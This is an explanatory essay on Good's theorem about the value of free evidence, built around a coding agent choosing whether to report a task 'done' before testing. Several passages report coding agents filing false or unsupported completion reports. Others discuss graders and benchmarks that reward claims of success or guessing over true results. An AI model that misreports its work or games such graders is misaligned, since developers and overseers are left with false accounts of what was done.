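# Good's theorem on the value of information, and when gathering evidence lowers expected payoff

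## The choice between acting now and checking first

Good's theorem is a result in decision theory, the study of how to choose without knowing all the facts. The British statistician I. J. Good published it in 1967 in "On the Principle of Total Evidence". Roughly, someone who chooses the option with the highest expected payoff, and who updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule, never expects to do worse by looking at free evidence before choosing. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, summarize it as "look before you leap if looking is free".

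Good was answering a puzzle that the philosopher A. J. Ayer had raised ten years earlier (recounted in Torsell 2024, *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*). Ayer imagined someone about to bet on a racehorse. The horse has one probability of winning given only that the champion jockey will ride it, and another given everything the bettor knows about the race. On the view of probability that Ayer was attacking, both figures are correct relative to their own evidence. Ayer asked why the bettor should then use the one based on more evidence. Good replied that the bettor can expect to win at least as much by doing so, and sometimes more.

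Many people find the conclusion too obvious to need a proof. Wheeler calls it Bayesian lore that cost-free information "can only help you, never hurt you". Why does looking first seem so safe, and why might an agent do better not to look when a grader (an outside person, program or model) decides its payoff?

### An agent with a finished program

In a simple example, a coding agent (an AI system that edits files and runs commands for a developer) has written a program but not yet tested it. The agent assigns a probability of 0.8 to the program being correct. It now has to report either "done" or "not confirmed". Reporting "done" earns 10 points if the program is correct and loses 20 if it is faulty. Reporting "not confirmed" earns 0 either way.

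Real agents often get this choice wrong. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) sampled 435 work reports from real conversations between developers and agents, and found that 162 (37.24%) contained at least one claim that the agent's own records contradicted or did not support. One agent merged changes, passed 225 tests, pushed a branch and reported "Done", but it had pushed to the wrong repository and had not updated the pull request as the developer had asked. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) reproduces an exchange in which a developer asks an agent to re-check a task item by item. The agent answers that all 10 items are in place, and the developer replies with a database error about a missing column.

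*AgentSWE* (2026), a study of coding agents that build other agents, compared the builders' final reports on two kinds of task with the record of what they had done. Nine reports conflicted with the record, and all nine claimed completion. None of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure conflicted with it. An agent that admits it is unsure makes few claims that a grader could find false, so it is reasonable for the example to assign the same payoff to "not confirmed" whatever the truth about the program.

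### States, acts and payoffs

Decision theorists break a problem like this into states, acts and outcomes. *States* are the ways the world might be that the agent can't control. Here there are two, "the program is right" and "the program is faulty", and exactly one of them holds. The agent has already written the program, so its report can't change which one. *Acts* are the things the agent can do, in this case file one report or the other. Each act together with each state produces an *outcome*, and a number, the payoff or *utility*, measures how good that outcome is for the agent. In Torsell's example, whether it rains this afternoon is a state, and whether a walker gets wet is an outcome.

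| | Program is right (0.8) | Program is faulty (0.2) | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report "done" | 10 | −20 | 4 |
| Report "not confirmed" | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The payoffs in the table are set as if the grader always discovers the truth about the program, but many graders don't. Yang and colleagues warn that an evaluator that gives credit for claims of success may reward the report rather than the work. An agent facing such an evaluator would need a different table.

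The size of the numbers is partly arbitrary. Adding 20 to every payoff and dividing by 10 turns the three different values into 3, 0 and 2 without changing which report is best. The relative spacing between them does matter. *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. If being dry but encumbered scores 5, being wet 0, and being dry and unencumbered 10, taking the umbrella has the higher expected score, 5 to 4. If the scores are instead 4, 2 and 8, the outcomes are ranked in the same order, but leaving the umbrella at home has the higher expected score, 4.4 to 4. So the choice can depend on how strongly the agent prefers being right to being silent, and being silent to being wrong, as well as on the order of those preferences.

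### Why "done" is worth 4

The 0.8 in the table is the agent's degree of belief, or *credence*, that the program is right. One way to interpret it is through betting. An agent with this credence should be willing to pay up to 80 for a ticket that returns 100 if the program is right. This interpretation gives a reason why the agent's probabilities for "right" and "faulty" have to add up to 1. If it gave 0.8 to one and 0.3 to the other, it would pay 80 for one ticket and 30 for the opposite ticket, collect 100 whatever happened, and lose 10. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* presents this argument, along with the worry that someone who hates the anxiety of gambling may turn down a good ticket without being any less confident.

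The *expected utility* of an act, or its expected payoff, is the average of its payoffs, each weighted by the agent's probability for the state in which it gets that payoff. For "done" this is

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 8 − 4 = 4.

For "not confirmed" it is 0. An agent that maximizes expected utility therefore reports "done", if it has to report now.

With some other probability p that the program is right, "done" is worth 10p − 20(1 − p), which simplifies to 30p − 20. That is above zero only when p is above 2/3. The agent in the example clears the bar, though not by a great deal. Suppose an agent knew nothing about its program except that its report came from a pool like the one Yang and colleagues sampled, where 62.76% of reports had no unfaithful claim in them. If it took that share as its probability, "done" would be worth about −1.2 and it should report "not confirmed". (An unfaithful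 claim and a faulty program are different things, so this shows only how little it takes to tip the choice.)

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proposes similar payoffs for tests of language models. Each question would state a confidence target t. A right answer would earn 1 point, "I don't know" would earn 0, and a wrong answer would lose t/(1 − t) points, so answering is worthwhile exactly when the model is more than t confident. If t is 2/3, the penalty is 2, so the report example is this rule with every number multiplied by ten. (The paper pairs a penalty of 2 with a target of 0.75, which looks like a slip, since its own formula gives 3.) *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), which scores systems that answer questions from a store of documents, uses a penalty of 4 and so a threshold of 0.8. Under that penalty, the agent in the example would lose 40 for a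 false "done". Its expected payoff from "done" would be 0, and it would have no reason to prefer either report.

Most tests don't penalize wrong answers. Nine of the ten benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined score answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". If the −20 in the table were 0, "done" would be worth 10p, which is more than "not confirmed" is worth to an agent that thinks its program has any chance of working.

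### What "expected" means

On any one report, the agent either gains 10 or loses 20. The expected payoff of 4 is what it would average over many such reports if its probabilities were accurate. In a hundred of them, it would gain 10 eighty times and lose 20 twenty times, for a total of 400.

Expected payoff in Good's theorem is an average weighted by the agent's own probabilities, whether or not they are accurate. Suppose an agent gives every program it writes a 0.8 chance of being right, when in fact only half of them are. It will expect to gain 4 points from each "done" report but will lose 5 on average. The same calculation can be done with objective chances, but Good used the agent's own degrees of belief. His theorem is therefore about what the agent should expect to gain from looking, and an agent with inaccurate probabilities can be wrong about that.

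With "expected" defined this way, a bad result doesn't prove that the choice was bad. If the agent reports "done" at 0.8 and the program turns out faulty, it loses 20, but reporting "done" was still the better choice given what it knew. A bad choice can also turn out well by luck. An agent that thinks its program 0.6 likely to be right and reports "done" anyway has accepted a bet worth −2, even if the program works and it collects 10. Janina Hosiasson, the Polish logician whose 1931 paper Torsell reads as a forerunner of Good's argument, gives the example of a photographer deciding whether to travel to a country town on Sunday to take pictures that need fine weather. He weighs what he would gain if it is fine against what he would lose if it rains, each by its probability. If he goes and it rains, he has wasted a day, but there was nothing wrong with his reasoning.

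### Learning from a test

Now give the agent a test that it can run before it reports. To begin with, make it a slightly flaky one. It fails every faulty program, but it also fails one right program in ten, perhaps because a server times out. The agent can work out in advance how likely each combination is:

| | Test passes | Test fails |
|---|---|---|
| Program is right | 0.72 | 0.08 |
| Program is faulty | 0 | 0.20 |

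The two findings, "passes" and "fails", form a *partition*, a set of possible findings of which exactly one is true. The standard way to update beliefs after seeing one of them is *conditionalization*, or updating by Bayes' rule, which the Stanford Encyclopedia's article on Bayesian epistemology describes as a procedure. Suppose the test fails. The agent sets every probability in the "passes" column to zero. The remaining probabilities, 0.08 and 0.20, add up to 0.28, so it divides both by 0.28 to make them add up to 1. The program now has a probability of 0.08/0.28, or about 0.29, of being right. The agent keeps the two remaining probabilities in the ratio two to five because the failed test gives it no reason to favour either possibility beyond what it already believed. In general, the new probability of a hypothesis H after learning E is the old probability of H and E together divided by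 the old probability of E.

After a failed test, the probability that the task is done is 0.29. Reporting "done" is then worth about −11, so the agent reports "not confirmed". After a pass, the probability is 1 and reporting "done" is worth the full 10.

Running the test will sometimes leave the agent worse off. In eight cases out of a hundred, the program is right but the test fails, and the agent settles for 0 when it would have had 10 without testing. Ahmed and Salow make the same concession about a bettor who listens to a free tip on a horse. The tip might mislead, and listening is better only "in expectation", by the bettor's probabilities beforehand. In another twenty cases, the test stops the agent from filing a false "done" and saves it 20 points each time. In the other seventy-two, the test changes nothing. The agent can't tell in advance which kind of case it is in, so it has to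 judge the test by all hundred together, and on these numbers the test is clearly worth running.

A failed test also feels like a loss even when the test is not flaky, because the agent had a prospect worth 4 before the test and has one worth 0 after the failure. But if there is a fault, it was there all along, and without the test the agent would have reported "done" and lost 20. Comparing acting now with checking first requires holding the probabilities fixed, and Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, does this by valuing both with the probabilities the agent has before the experiment. Collecting evidence is then itself a kind of bet. The preamble to *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (1990), a note that Frank Ramsey left unpublished at his death in 1930, describes it as "gambling with expectation".

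Finally, suppose the test has no false alarms, so that it fails exactly when the program is faulty. Running it costs nothing and changes neither the program nor the payoffs. If the agent reports at once, its best report is "done", with an expected payoff of 4. It could instead run the test and then choose its report, and the same probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 give the expected payoff of doing so. The difference between the two expected payoffs is the *value of information*, the most the agent should be willing to give up to see the test result. How large is it, and could it ever be negative?

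## Why free evidence should never lower expected payoff

An agent that tests first will see a pass with probability 0.8, report "done" and earn 10. With probability 0.2 it will see a failure, report "not confirmed" and earn 0. Its expected payoff is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, compared with 4 for reporting "done" without testing, so the test is worth 4. All of this gain comes from avoiding the loss of 20 when the test fails (0.2 × 20 = 4), since after a pass the agent reports "done" as it would have anyway.

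An agent has four possible plans for using a test result, and listing them helps show why this value can't be negative.

| Plan | Program is right (0.8) | Program is faulty (0.2) | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Done" whatever the result | 10 | −20 | 4 |
| "Not confirmed" whatever the result | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Done" after a pass, "not confirmed" after a failure | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| "Not confirmed" after a pass, "done" after a failure | 0 | −20 | −4 |

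An agent that reports without testing has to make the same report whatever the test would have shown, so its highest expected payoff is 4. An agent that tests can still get 4 by ignoring the result. It also has two plans that depend on the result, and adding plans can't lower the value of the best one.

That is most of the theorem, but the agent in the example doesn't commit to a plan before the test. It sees the result, updates its probabilities and files whichever report then looks best. Good's proof shows that an agent that chooses this way, one finding at a time, ends up following the best plan on the list.

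### The proof

This version follows the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz's layout in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, a blog post that later argues against the theorem. Let A be an act, H a state, and E a finding. Let u(A, H) be the payoff of A in H, and let V(A | E) be the expected payoff of A for an agent that has just learned E. Σ means "add up over".

1. The expected payoff of an act A now is Σ P(H) × u(A, H), adding up over the states.
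2. Exactly one of the findings is true, so P(H) equals Σ P(E) × P(H | E), adding up over the findings. Substituting this into line 1 turns the expected payoff of A into Σ P(E) × V(A | E). What an act is worth now is the average of what it would be worth after each finding.
3. An agent that chooses now picks the act for which this average is highest. It gets max Σ P(E) × V(A | E), the maximum of an average.
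4. An agent that looks first will learn some finding E and then pick the act with the highest V(A | E). It doesn't yet know which finding it will learn, so its expected payoff is Σ P(E) × max V(A | E), the average of the maxima.
5. Call the act chosen in line 3 A*. After any finding E, the best act is worth at least as much as A*, because A* is still one of the options. So max V(A | E) is at least V(A* | E) for every E. Multiplying each side by P(E) and adding up over the findings shows that line 4 is at least as large as line 3.

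Diners who each order for themselves will, on average, like their food at least as much as if they all had to share one dish, because each of them can still order that dish. Skyrms makes the same point about the formulas for expected payoff with and without the evidence, which both add up over findings and pick the best act, but in opposite orders.

In the report example, "done" is worth 10 after a pass and −20 after a failure. Line 3 averages these to get 4, which is more than 0. Line 4 takes the payoff of the better report after each result, 10 after a pass and 0 after a failure, and averages those to get 8.

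The proof doesn't require the test to be reliable. The flaky test from the last section fails one correct program in ten, and after a failure the agent reports "not confirmed". The agent's expected payoff with this test is 0.72 × 10 = 7.2, so even the flaky test is worth 3.2.

### When the gain is zero

Looking at free evidence raises the agent's expected payoff only if some finding that the agent thinks possible would make it prefer another option to its present choice. A finding that only changes its probabilities isn't enough.

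Suppose the agent has a much weaker test, which fails one faulty program in five and one right program in ten. A failure has probability 0.08 + 0.04 = 0.12 and lowers the agent's probability that the program is right from 0.8 to 2/3. A pass raises it to about 0.82. At 2/3, "done" and "not confirmed" both have an expected payoff of 0, so the agent loses nothing by reporting "done" after either result. The test therefore has no value to the agent, even though it changes the agent's beliefs. If the test failed two faulty programs in five, a failure would lower the probability to 1/2, the agent would switch to "not confirmed", and the test would raise its expected payoff by 0.8.

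This case also shows that a common statement of the condition is a little too strong. Torsell writes that looking is strictly better unless the same set of acts is best after every finding. With the weak test, only "done" is best after a pass, and the two reports tie after a failure, so the sets differ, yet looking gains nothing. Looking gains nothing whenever one act is among the best after every finding.

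Skyrms illustrates the theorem with a graph. For the report example, the horizontal axis would show the probability that the program is right, and the vertical axis would show expected payoff. "Not confirmed" is a flat line at 0. "Done" is a straight line that rises from −20 at probability 0 to 10 at probability 1, crossing the flat line at 2/3. An agent that reports now picks the report with the higher expected payoff, so its expected payoff follows the flat line up to 2/3 and the rising line after that. A curve that bends only upwards, like this one, is *convex*. Taking the higher of several straight lines at each point always gives a convex curve.

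A reliable test moves the agent to one end of the graph or the other, where it gets 0 or 10. Before the test, the agent's expected payoff lies on the straight line between those two end points. At 0.8 this line is at height 8 and the curve is at 4, so the test is worth the difference, 4. A straight line between two points on a convex curve never dips below the curve, which is the theorem in graphical form. The flaky test has a shorter line, from height 0 at about 0.29 to height 10 at 1, and at 0.8 its height is 7.2.

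The gap for a reliable test is largest at 2/3, where the agent is indifferent between the two reports and the test is worth about 6.7. It shrinks as the agent grows more confident, reaching zero only when the agent is certain. An agent that is 0.99 sure its program works still gains 0.2 by running the test. Being nearly sure is a good reason not to pay much for a test, but not a reason to refuse a free one.

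### From Hosiasson to Good

Others had asked before Ayer why anyone should prefer the probability based on more evidence. Torsell traces the problem to a 1914 book by the philosopher C. D. Broad, and to the economist John Maynard Keynes, who took it up in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921). New evidence can lower the probability of a conclusion, but Keynes held that it always adds to what he called the "weight" of the argument. He found it a "highly perplexing" question whether, when two probabilities are equal, someone should prefer to act on the one with more evidence behind it.

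Hosiasson published an answer in the journal *Mind* in January 1931. She compares two people who bet many times on the same kind of event, one of whom knows more about each case. Torsell illustrates her argument with coins drawn from a bag. Red coins land heads with chance 0.8 and blue coins with chance 0.3. If the bag holds only these coins and the average chance of heads is 0.5, two in five are red. Suppose the bettor can back heads or tails, and each bet wins or loses one unit. A bettor who can't see the colours expects to break even. A bettor who can see them backs heads on red and tails on blue. Over a hundred flips, she expects to gain 24 units from the forty red coins and 24 from the sixty blue ones. On every flip she can still make the bet that was best without the colours, so she switches only when she expects to do at least as well with another.

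Hosiasson gave the argument in two versions. In the first, the bettor's probabilities match the actual frequencies, so the better-informed bettor actually wins at least as much as the other. But Hosiasson saw no necessary link between probabilities and frequencies, so her second version compares only expected gains. It still makes an assumption about how often each kind of case comes up, though Torsell thinks her equations don't need that assumption. Good's version doesn't make it, and covers any choice among a list of acts, while Hosiasson's covers a series of bets.

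Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, argues that Good's main contribution was a definition. The value of a set of beliefs is the payoff of the act those beliefs would lead someone to choose, and the value of evidence is the value of the beliefs it leads to. Given this definition, the theorem takes a few lines to prove.

Ramsey had reached the result independently in his unpublished two-page manuscript note. Hosiasson spent the academic year 1929–30 in Cambridge and acknowledged a debt to another of Ramsey's unpublished papers, "Truth and Probability", which his friend Richard Braithwaite had let her read.

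Ramsey's case differs from the others because, according to Skyrms, choosing an act in Ramsey's note means setting the values of some continuous variables. The best values shift as the probability shifts, so the curve of best payoffs has no straight stretches and any relevant evidence is worth something. The weak test was worth nothing to the coding agent because the agent has only two reports to choose from. If it had to report a number between 0 and 1 instead, under a scoring rule that rewards honest numbers, even the weak test would be worth running.

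Savage proved a form of the theorem in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), and Good's proof uses that book's decision theory. Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer treated the value of sampling in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961), and Good acknowledged them and a 1965 textbook by Dennis Lindley. Economists usually cite David Blackwell's "Comparison of Experiments" (1951), which Pettigrew says extended the result considerably. According to a footnote in the proceedings of the conference where Ayer presented his puzzle, the astronomer Ernst Öpik had a mathematical argument that more information raises expected gain, but Torsell could find no published version.

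Good didn't claim much originality for his three-page note. He thought its main value was connecting Ayer's question to the principle of maximizing expected utility, a connection that "seventeen distinguished philosophers of science" had overlooked. The seventeen were Ayer and the people who discussed his paper at the conference.

Good also addressed the objection that his theorem is about gathering new evidence, while Ayer had asked why people should use all the evidence they already have. He replied that what someone already knows is like a record, and that consulting the record is an observation. If consulting it is nearly free, the theorem applies. This fits coding agents well, since they keep a literal record of the commands they have run and the output they got. By rereading that log, an agent could catch many false claims of the kind that Yang and colleagues found. Schurz (2024), in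 *The Principle of Total Evidence*, also builds on Good's proof to defend the rule that people should base their beliefs on all their evidence. He then discusses an apparent conflict with anti-discrimination policies, which require employers to ignore an applicant's sex.

### Evidence that falls short of certainty

Good's proof assumes that the agent learns its finding for certain, but agents often observe something without becoming certain of it. For example, an agent might see the test output scroll past and not be sure it read the last line correctly.

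The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for such cases, which he called *probability kinematics*. The glimpse changes the agent's probability that the test passed, say to 0.9, but the agent's probabilities given a pass and given a failure stay the same. Ordinary conditionalization is the special case in which the probability of a pass becomes 1 or 0. Graves (1989) proved in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* that Good's result holds for an agent that follows Jeffrey's rule.

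Suppose the test is the reliable one, and the agent expects the glimpse to leave it 0.9 sure of a pass with probability 0.8, and 0.4 sure otherwise. At 0.9, "done" is worth 7. At 0.4, the agent reports "not confirmed" and gets 0. Its expected payoff is 0.8 × 7 = 5.6, so the glimpse is worth 1.6, which is positive but less than a clear look would be worth.

Graves's proof, as Skyrms explains it, treats the agent's future probabilities as the finding. The agent may be unable to describe exactly what it will see in the glimpse, but it can describe how sure it might be afterward, such as "I will be 0.9 sure" or "I will be 0.4 sure". These descriptions form a partition, so Good's proof works as before.

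Skyrms noticed that this argument hardly depends on Jeffrey's rule. It works for any change of belief, including one that comes from thinking harder without any new observation, as long as the agent trusts the change. His condition for trust, which he labels M, is that the agent's present probability for a claim, given that it will later have probability x for that claim, is x. For example, the agent must now think that, of the cases where it ends up 0.9 sure of its program after rereading the code, the program is right in nine out of ten. The agent's present probability therefore equals the average of the probabilities it expects to have later. Because the payoff curve is convex, its average height at several points is at least its height at the average of those points, which gives the theorem again.

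People sometimes state only a consequence of the condition, that the present probability equals the expected future one. This isn't enough by itself. Suppose an agent is 0.8 confident that its program works, and its confidence then changes at random, to 0.9 four times in five and to 0.4 otherwise, whether or not the program works. Its expected future confidence is still 0.8. But it would now report "done" only four times in five, with an average payoff of 4 each time, so its expected payoff is 3.2. It could have expected 4 by reporting before its confidence changed. Condition M rules this agent out because, even given that its confidence will fall to 0.4, it should now think the program is 0.8 likely to work, rather than 0.4.

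Skyrms gives the example of Ulysses and the sirens. Ulysses believes that the rocks are dangerous and that the sirens' song would make him stop believing it. Even supposing that he will later think the rocks are safe, he now thinks they are dangerous. So he arranges not to hear the song, and to be unable to act on it if he does. Skyrms points out that a bookmaker who knows no more than Ulysses could offer him bets before and after the song that together guarantee Ulysses a loss. Such a loss would prove that his beliefs before and after the song don't fit together, but Ulysses already knows that, and it is why he is right to avoid the song.

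### Seven premises

The proof relies on several conditions mentioned above and on others that it leaves implicit. The list below gives seven, each with a case in which it fails.

1. *The agent maximizes expected utility, using one probability function.* An agent that represents its uncertainty by a whole set of probability functions may sometimes do better to ignore relevant information, according to *When Ignorance Is Bliss*.
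2. *The agent is certain that it will update correctly and act on the result.* Skyrms imagines a prisoner who expects a mindworm in his brain to make him believe the opposite of whatever an experiment shows.
3. *The possible findings form a partition.* Someone who glances at a clock with no markings learns only roughly where the hand is, and the rough readings overlap.
4. *Act-state independence holds.* A predictor may have filled some boxes with money according to whether she foresaw that the chooser would look.
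5. *The same acts stay available.* Someone who strikes a match to find out whether it is dry can't strike it again.
6. *Looking costs nothing.* A test worth 4 points isn't worth running if it costs 5.
7. *Payoffs don't depend on what the agent knows.* A theatregoer enjoys a mystery play less after learning who did it.

An agent with the mindworm reads every test result backwards, so it reports "not confirmed" after a pass and "done" after a failure, which is the plan worth −4 in the table at the start of this section. Skyrms's compulsive loser, who updates perfectly and then picks the worst act, follows the same plan. Even an agent that isn't sure it will make such a mistake can have reason not to test. If it thinks there is a chance q that it will read the result backwards, testing is worth 8 − 12q. When q is above 1/3, that is less than the 4 it expects without testing. Neth concludes more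 generally in *Rational Aversion to Information* that an agent unsure how it will update can be rationally required to turn down free and relevant evidence, and thinks there are good reasons to be unsure.

Skyrms describes an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry until the crucial moment. Abbott keeps asking whether it is still dry, and Costello finally explains how he can be so sure: "I lit it a little while ago to make sure." Lighting the match gave him excellent evidence about it but also used it up, so he could no longer act on what he had learned.

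The mystery play example comes from Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld. Schwarz describes a similar case, adapted from Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele. Someone can read a crime novel or a biography, and prefers the novel for its suspense. They could read a plot summary first, but then they would prefer the biography. They are right to refuse the summary, although it is true, takes no effort to read and bears on the choice.

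Skyrms warns that a policy of always gathering more evidence can fail to be free even when each piece is. Suppose there is always one more piece of free evidence available, and the agent can always put off its choice a little longer. If it always waits for the next piece, it will never act and will end up with nothing. Good's proof compares choosing now with choosing after looking at the evidence, so it doesn't cover an agent that never chooses.

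### Whether "free" does all the work

A defender of the theorem can reply that the evidence in the match and novel examples wasn't free. Costello used up the match to get his evidence, and the reader of the plot summary would lose the suspense. One commenter on Schwarz's post argues that reading the novel unspoiled and reading it spoiled are different acts, and that reading the plot summary makes the better one unavailable.

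This reply is correct about both cases, but applying it too broadly risks making the theorem trivial. If evidence counts as costly whenever someone would be better off without it, the theorem is true by definition.

Skyrms uses two conditions to define "free" without mentioning whether looking raises expected payoff. The first is that a given outcome of a given act, in a given state, has the same value whatever the agent has found out. The second is that, once the state and the act are settled, the finding doesn't change the chances of each outcome. Someone can check these conditions one act and one state at a time, before working out whether to look. For example, in the state where the match is dry, striking it no longer produces a flame after Costello's test, so we can tell that the test wasn't free without calculating its value.

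With "free" defined this way, the theorem rules out refusing a test only because it is flaky, its result might be disappointing, or one is nearly sure already. When an agent that maximizes expected utility is right to refuse a test, at least one of the seven premises must be false in its situation, so one can look for the reason by checking each premise.

Schwarz thinks the problems go deeper than cost. Even granting that the agent will update correctly and that the finding doesn't change what each act pays in each state, he calls the conclusion "clearly false". In one of his cases, the chooser faces a black box and a white box and can look out of a window to see whether it is raining. A reliable predictor has put $1 in the black box if she foresaw that the chooser would look, or $2 in the white box if she foresaw that the chooser wouldn't. The chooser gives each prediction a probability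 of one half. Without looking, the chooser takes the white box and expects $1. After looking, the chooser will be confident that the dollar is in the black box and will take that one. But by the chooser's initial probabilities, that policy is worth only 50 cents.

In another of his cases, a psychologist has worked out which box the chooser would pick with no evidence, and has put $1 in it. Someone else then offers the chooser a note that says which box holds the dollar and is 90% likely to be correct. Ignoring the note guarantees the dollar, while following it has an expected payoff of 90 cents.

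Looking out of a window costs nothing and leaves the boxes as they were, so it is hard to deny that these looks are free. The cases violate act-state independence instead. In the window case, looking is evidence about where the money is, and in the note case, the chooser's unaided pick is evidence about it. This is why the list includes act-state independence as a separate premise. Schwarz's cases are good evidence that Good's proof needs the premise and that a reader of Good's original note could easily miss it, but they don't show that the theorem is false once the premise is stated.

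His most general objection is that, in realistic cases, findings never form a partition. Someone who reads the plot summary learns who the villain is, and also learns that they now know it. So the full finding is something like "the butler did it, and I know that he did". Findings of this kind don't cover every possibility, because they leave out the possibility that the reader never looks at the summary. Strictly speaking, the substitution in line 2 of the proof therefore fails.

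This is logically correct, but it matters only when the extra part of the finding affects the probabilities or payoffs. When a coding agent sees its test pass, it learns "the test passed, and I know that it did". If its knowing doesn't affect whether the program works or the payoff from each report, it can drop the second half of the finding without changing any number in the proof. If its knowing does affect either of these, as it does for the reader of the crime novel, then the premise that payoffs don't depend on what the agent knows is already false.

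## Decision rules that allow refusing free evidence

Good's proof assumes an agent that maximizes expected utility and assigns one probability to each state. Some philosophers think a rational agent may follow other decision rules. Under several of these rules, an agent will sometimes turn down a test that is free in every sense defined above, or even pay not to see the result. We could count this against the rules, or we could conclude that a rational agent need not satisfy this assumption about the agent in Good's proof.

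### Extra weight for the worst outcomes

The coding agent values "done" at 4, a plain average that leaves out how much the agent might dread losing 20. Buchak (2017), in *Faith and steadfastness in the face of counter-evidence*, uses *risk-weighted expected utility*, a rule that lets an agent be more cautious. Besides probabilities and payoffs, it includes how much the agent cares about the worse possibilities compared with the better ones.

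The rule starts from another way of calculating an expected payoff, which is to take the worst payoff and add each successive improvement, multiplied by the probability of doing at least that well. For "done", this gives −20 + 0.8 × 30 = 4, as before. Buchak applies a function r to each of these probabilities before multiplying. The function never decreases, and it runs from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the result is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², a probability of 0.8 counts as only 0.64, and "done" is worth −20 + 0.64 × 30 = −0.8. A coding agent with this attitude to risk would report "not confirmed".

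This agent refuses evidence only when it is weaker than the reliable test. The reliable test leaves the agent with either 0 or 10, which it values at 0.64 × 10 = 6.4, so the test is worth more to it than the 4 it is worth to an expected-utility maximizer.

In Buchak's example, Mary is choosing a business partner. Andy is worth 9 to her if he is honest and −1 if he has committed fraud. Bob is worth 7 either way. Investigators will soon report whether Andy is guilty, and Mary can wait for their report at no cost. She is 0.9 sure he is innocent, and her risk function is r(p) = p².

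| | Innocent, report clears him (0.80) | Innocent, report blames him (0.10) | Guilty, report blames him (0.02) | Guilty, report clears him (0.08) | Risk-weighted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose Andy now | 9 | 9 | −1 | −1 | 7.1 |
| Choose Bob now | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Wait, then choose | 9 | 7 | 7 | −1 | 7.05 |

The value of waiting is −1 + 0.92² × 8 + 0.8² × 2, or about 7.05, so Mary should choose Andy without waiting for the report. If she waited and the report blamed him, her confidence in him would fall to 0.83. By her rule, choosing him would then be worth 5.94, and she would choose Bob.

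A bad report on Andy is wrong five times out of six. In ten cases out of a hundred it would lead Mary to give up an honest partner, losing 2 each time, and in two cases it would save her 8. An expected-utility maximizer with Mary's beliefs would lose nothing by reading the report, because she would keep Andy even after a bad one, when he would still be worth about 7.3 to her. Mary would switch because, once a bad report has come in, she no longer counts the cases in which the report would have cleared Andy. The chance that he is guilty has risen from one in ten to one in six, and her rule penalizes that rise heavily.

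Buchak uses the example to explain faith, which she defines as a willingness to commit to a risky act without first looking for more evidence. A person with faith in a bridge doesn't test it before stepping onto it. On her account, this can be rational if the person is already confident, contrary evidence would be inconclusive, and either waiting would reduce the payoff or the person is averse to risk.

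Suppose the coding agent has Mary's risk function and is 0.9 sure that its program is correct. Reporting "done" without testing is worth 4.3 to it. The weak test from the last section wouldn't change its report, so running it makes no difference. The stronger version, which fails two in five faulty programs, would make the agent report "not confirmed" after a failure. Running it first is worth only 4.23, so the agent should skip it. A fully reliable test would raise the value to 8.1. The agent refuses only tests that are strong enough to change its report but too weak to make the change worthwhile, and here refusing avoids a loss of only about 0.07.

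### Why the refusals come with the rule

Buchak's rule can accommodate the Allais preferences, a well-known pattern of choices that expected utility theory rules out. Campbell-Moore and Salow (2019), in *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence*, illustrate the pattern with four lotteries of 100 tickets each. The last column gives each lottery's value under r(p) = p², assuming each extra dollar adds the same utility.

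| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 | Risk-weighted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | 1,000 |
| Lottery 2 | $0 | $2,000 | $1,000 | 990.1 |
| Lottery 3 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $0 | 12.1 |
| Lottery 4 | $0 | $2,000 | $0 | 20 |

Many people prefer lottery 1 to lottery 2 because it is safe, and lottery 4 to lottery 3 because neither is safe and lottery 4 might pay more. An expected-utility maximizer can't have both preferences, because the two choices differ only in what tickets 12 to 100 pay, and within each choice those tickets pay the same whichever lottery the person picks.

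Suppose someone with these values has to choose between lotteries 1 and 2, and a friend offers to tell her whether her ticket is between 1 and 11. If it is, lottery 2 gives her a 10/11 chance of $2,000, which is worth about 1,653 under her rule, so she will take it. If it isn't, both lotteries pay $1,000. Hearing the answer therefore amounts to choosing lottery 2. She prefers lottery 1, so she would pay nearly $10 to stop her friend from telling her.

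Wakker (1988), in *Nonexpected Utility as Aversion of Information*, argued that anyone who violates *independence* will sometimes prefer to refuse free evidence. Independence requires that someone who prefers A to B also prefer a lottery that gives A with some probability, and C otherwise, to one that gives B with that probability, and C otherwise. Suppose someone prefers A to B but reverses that preference when each is mixed with C. If she learns beforehand whether the lottery will give her C, she will pick A whenever it won't. Learning this therefore leaves her with the mixture of A and C, which she likes less than the mixture of B and C, so by her own preferences she would do better not to know. Sobel (1989), in *Commentaries on "Nonexpected utility as aversion of information"*, objected that Wakker's defence of independence addresses one particular formal set-up, in which every distribution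 of probabilities over prizes counts as a lottery.

These calculations also assume that the agent predicts what it will choose after looking and treats that choice as fixed, which decision theorists call *sophisticated choice*. Under *resolute choice*, the agent instead adopts the best plan and sticks to it. If Mary could resolve to choose Andy whatever the report said, she could read it safely, but after a bad report she would have to choose a partner she no longer prefers. Campbell-Moore and Salow accept that resolute choice restores the advice to look, though "somewhat trivially".

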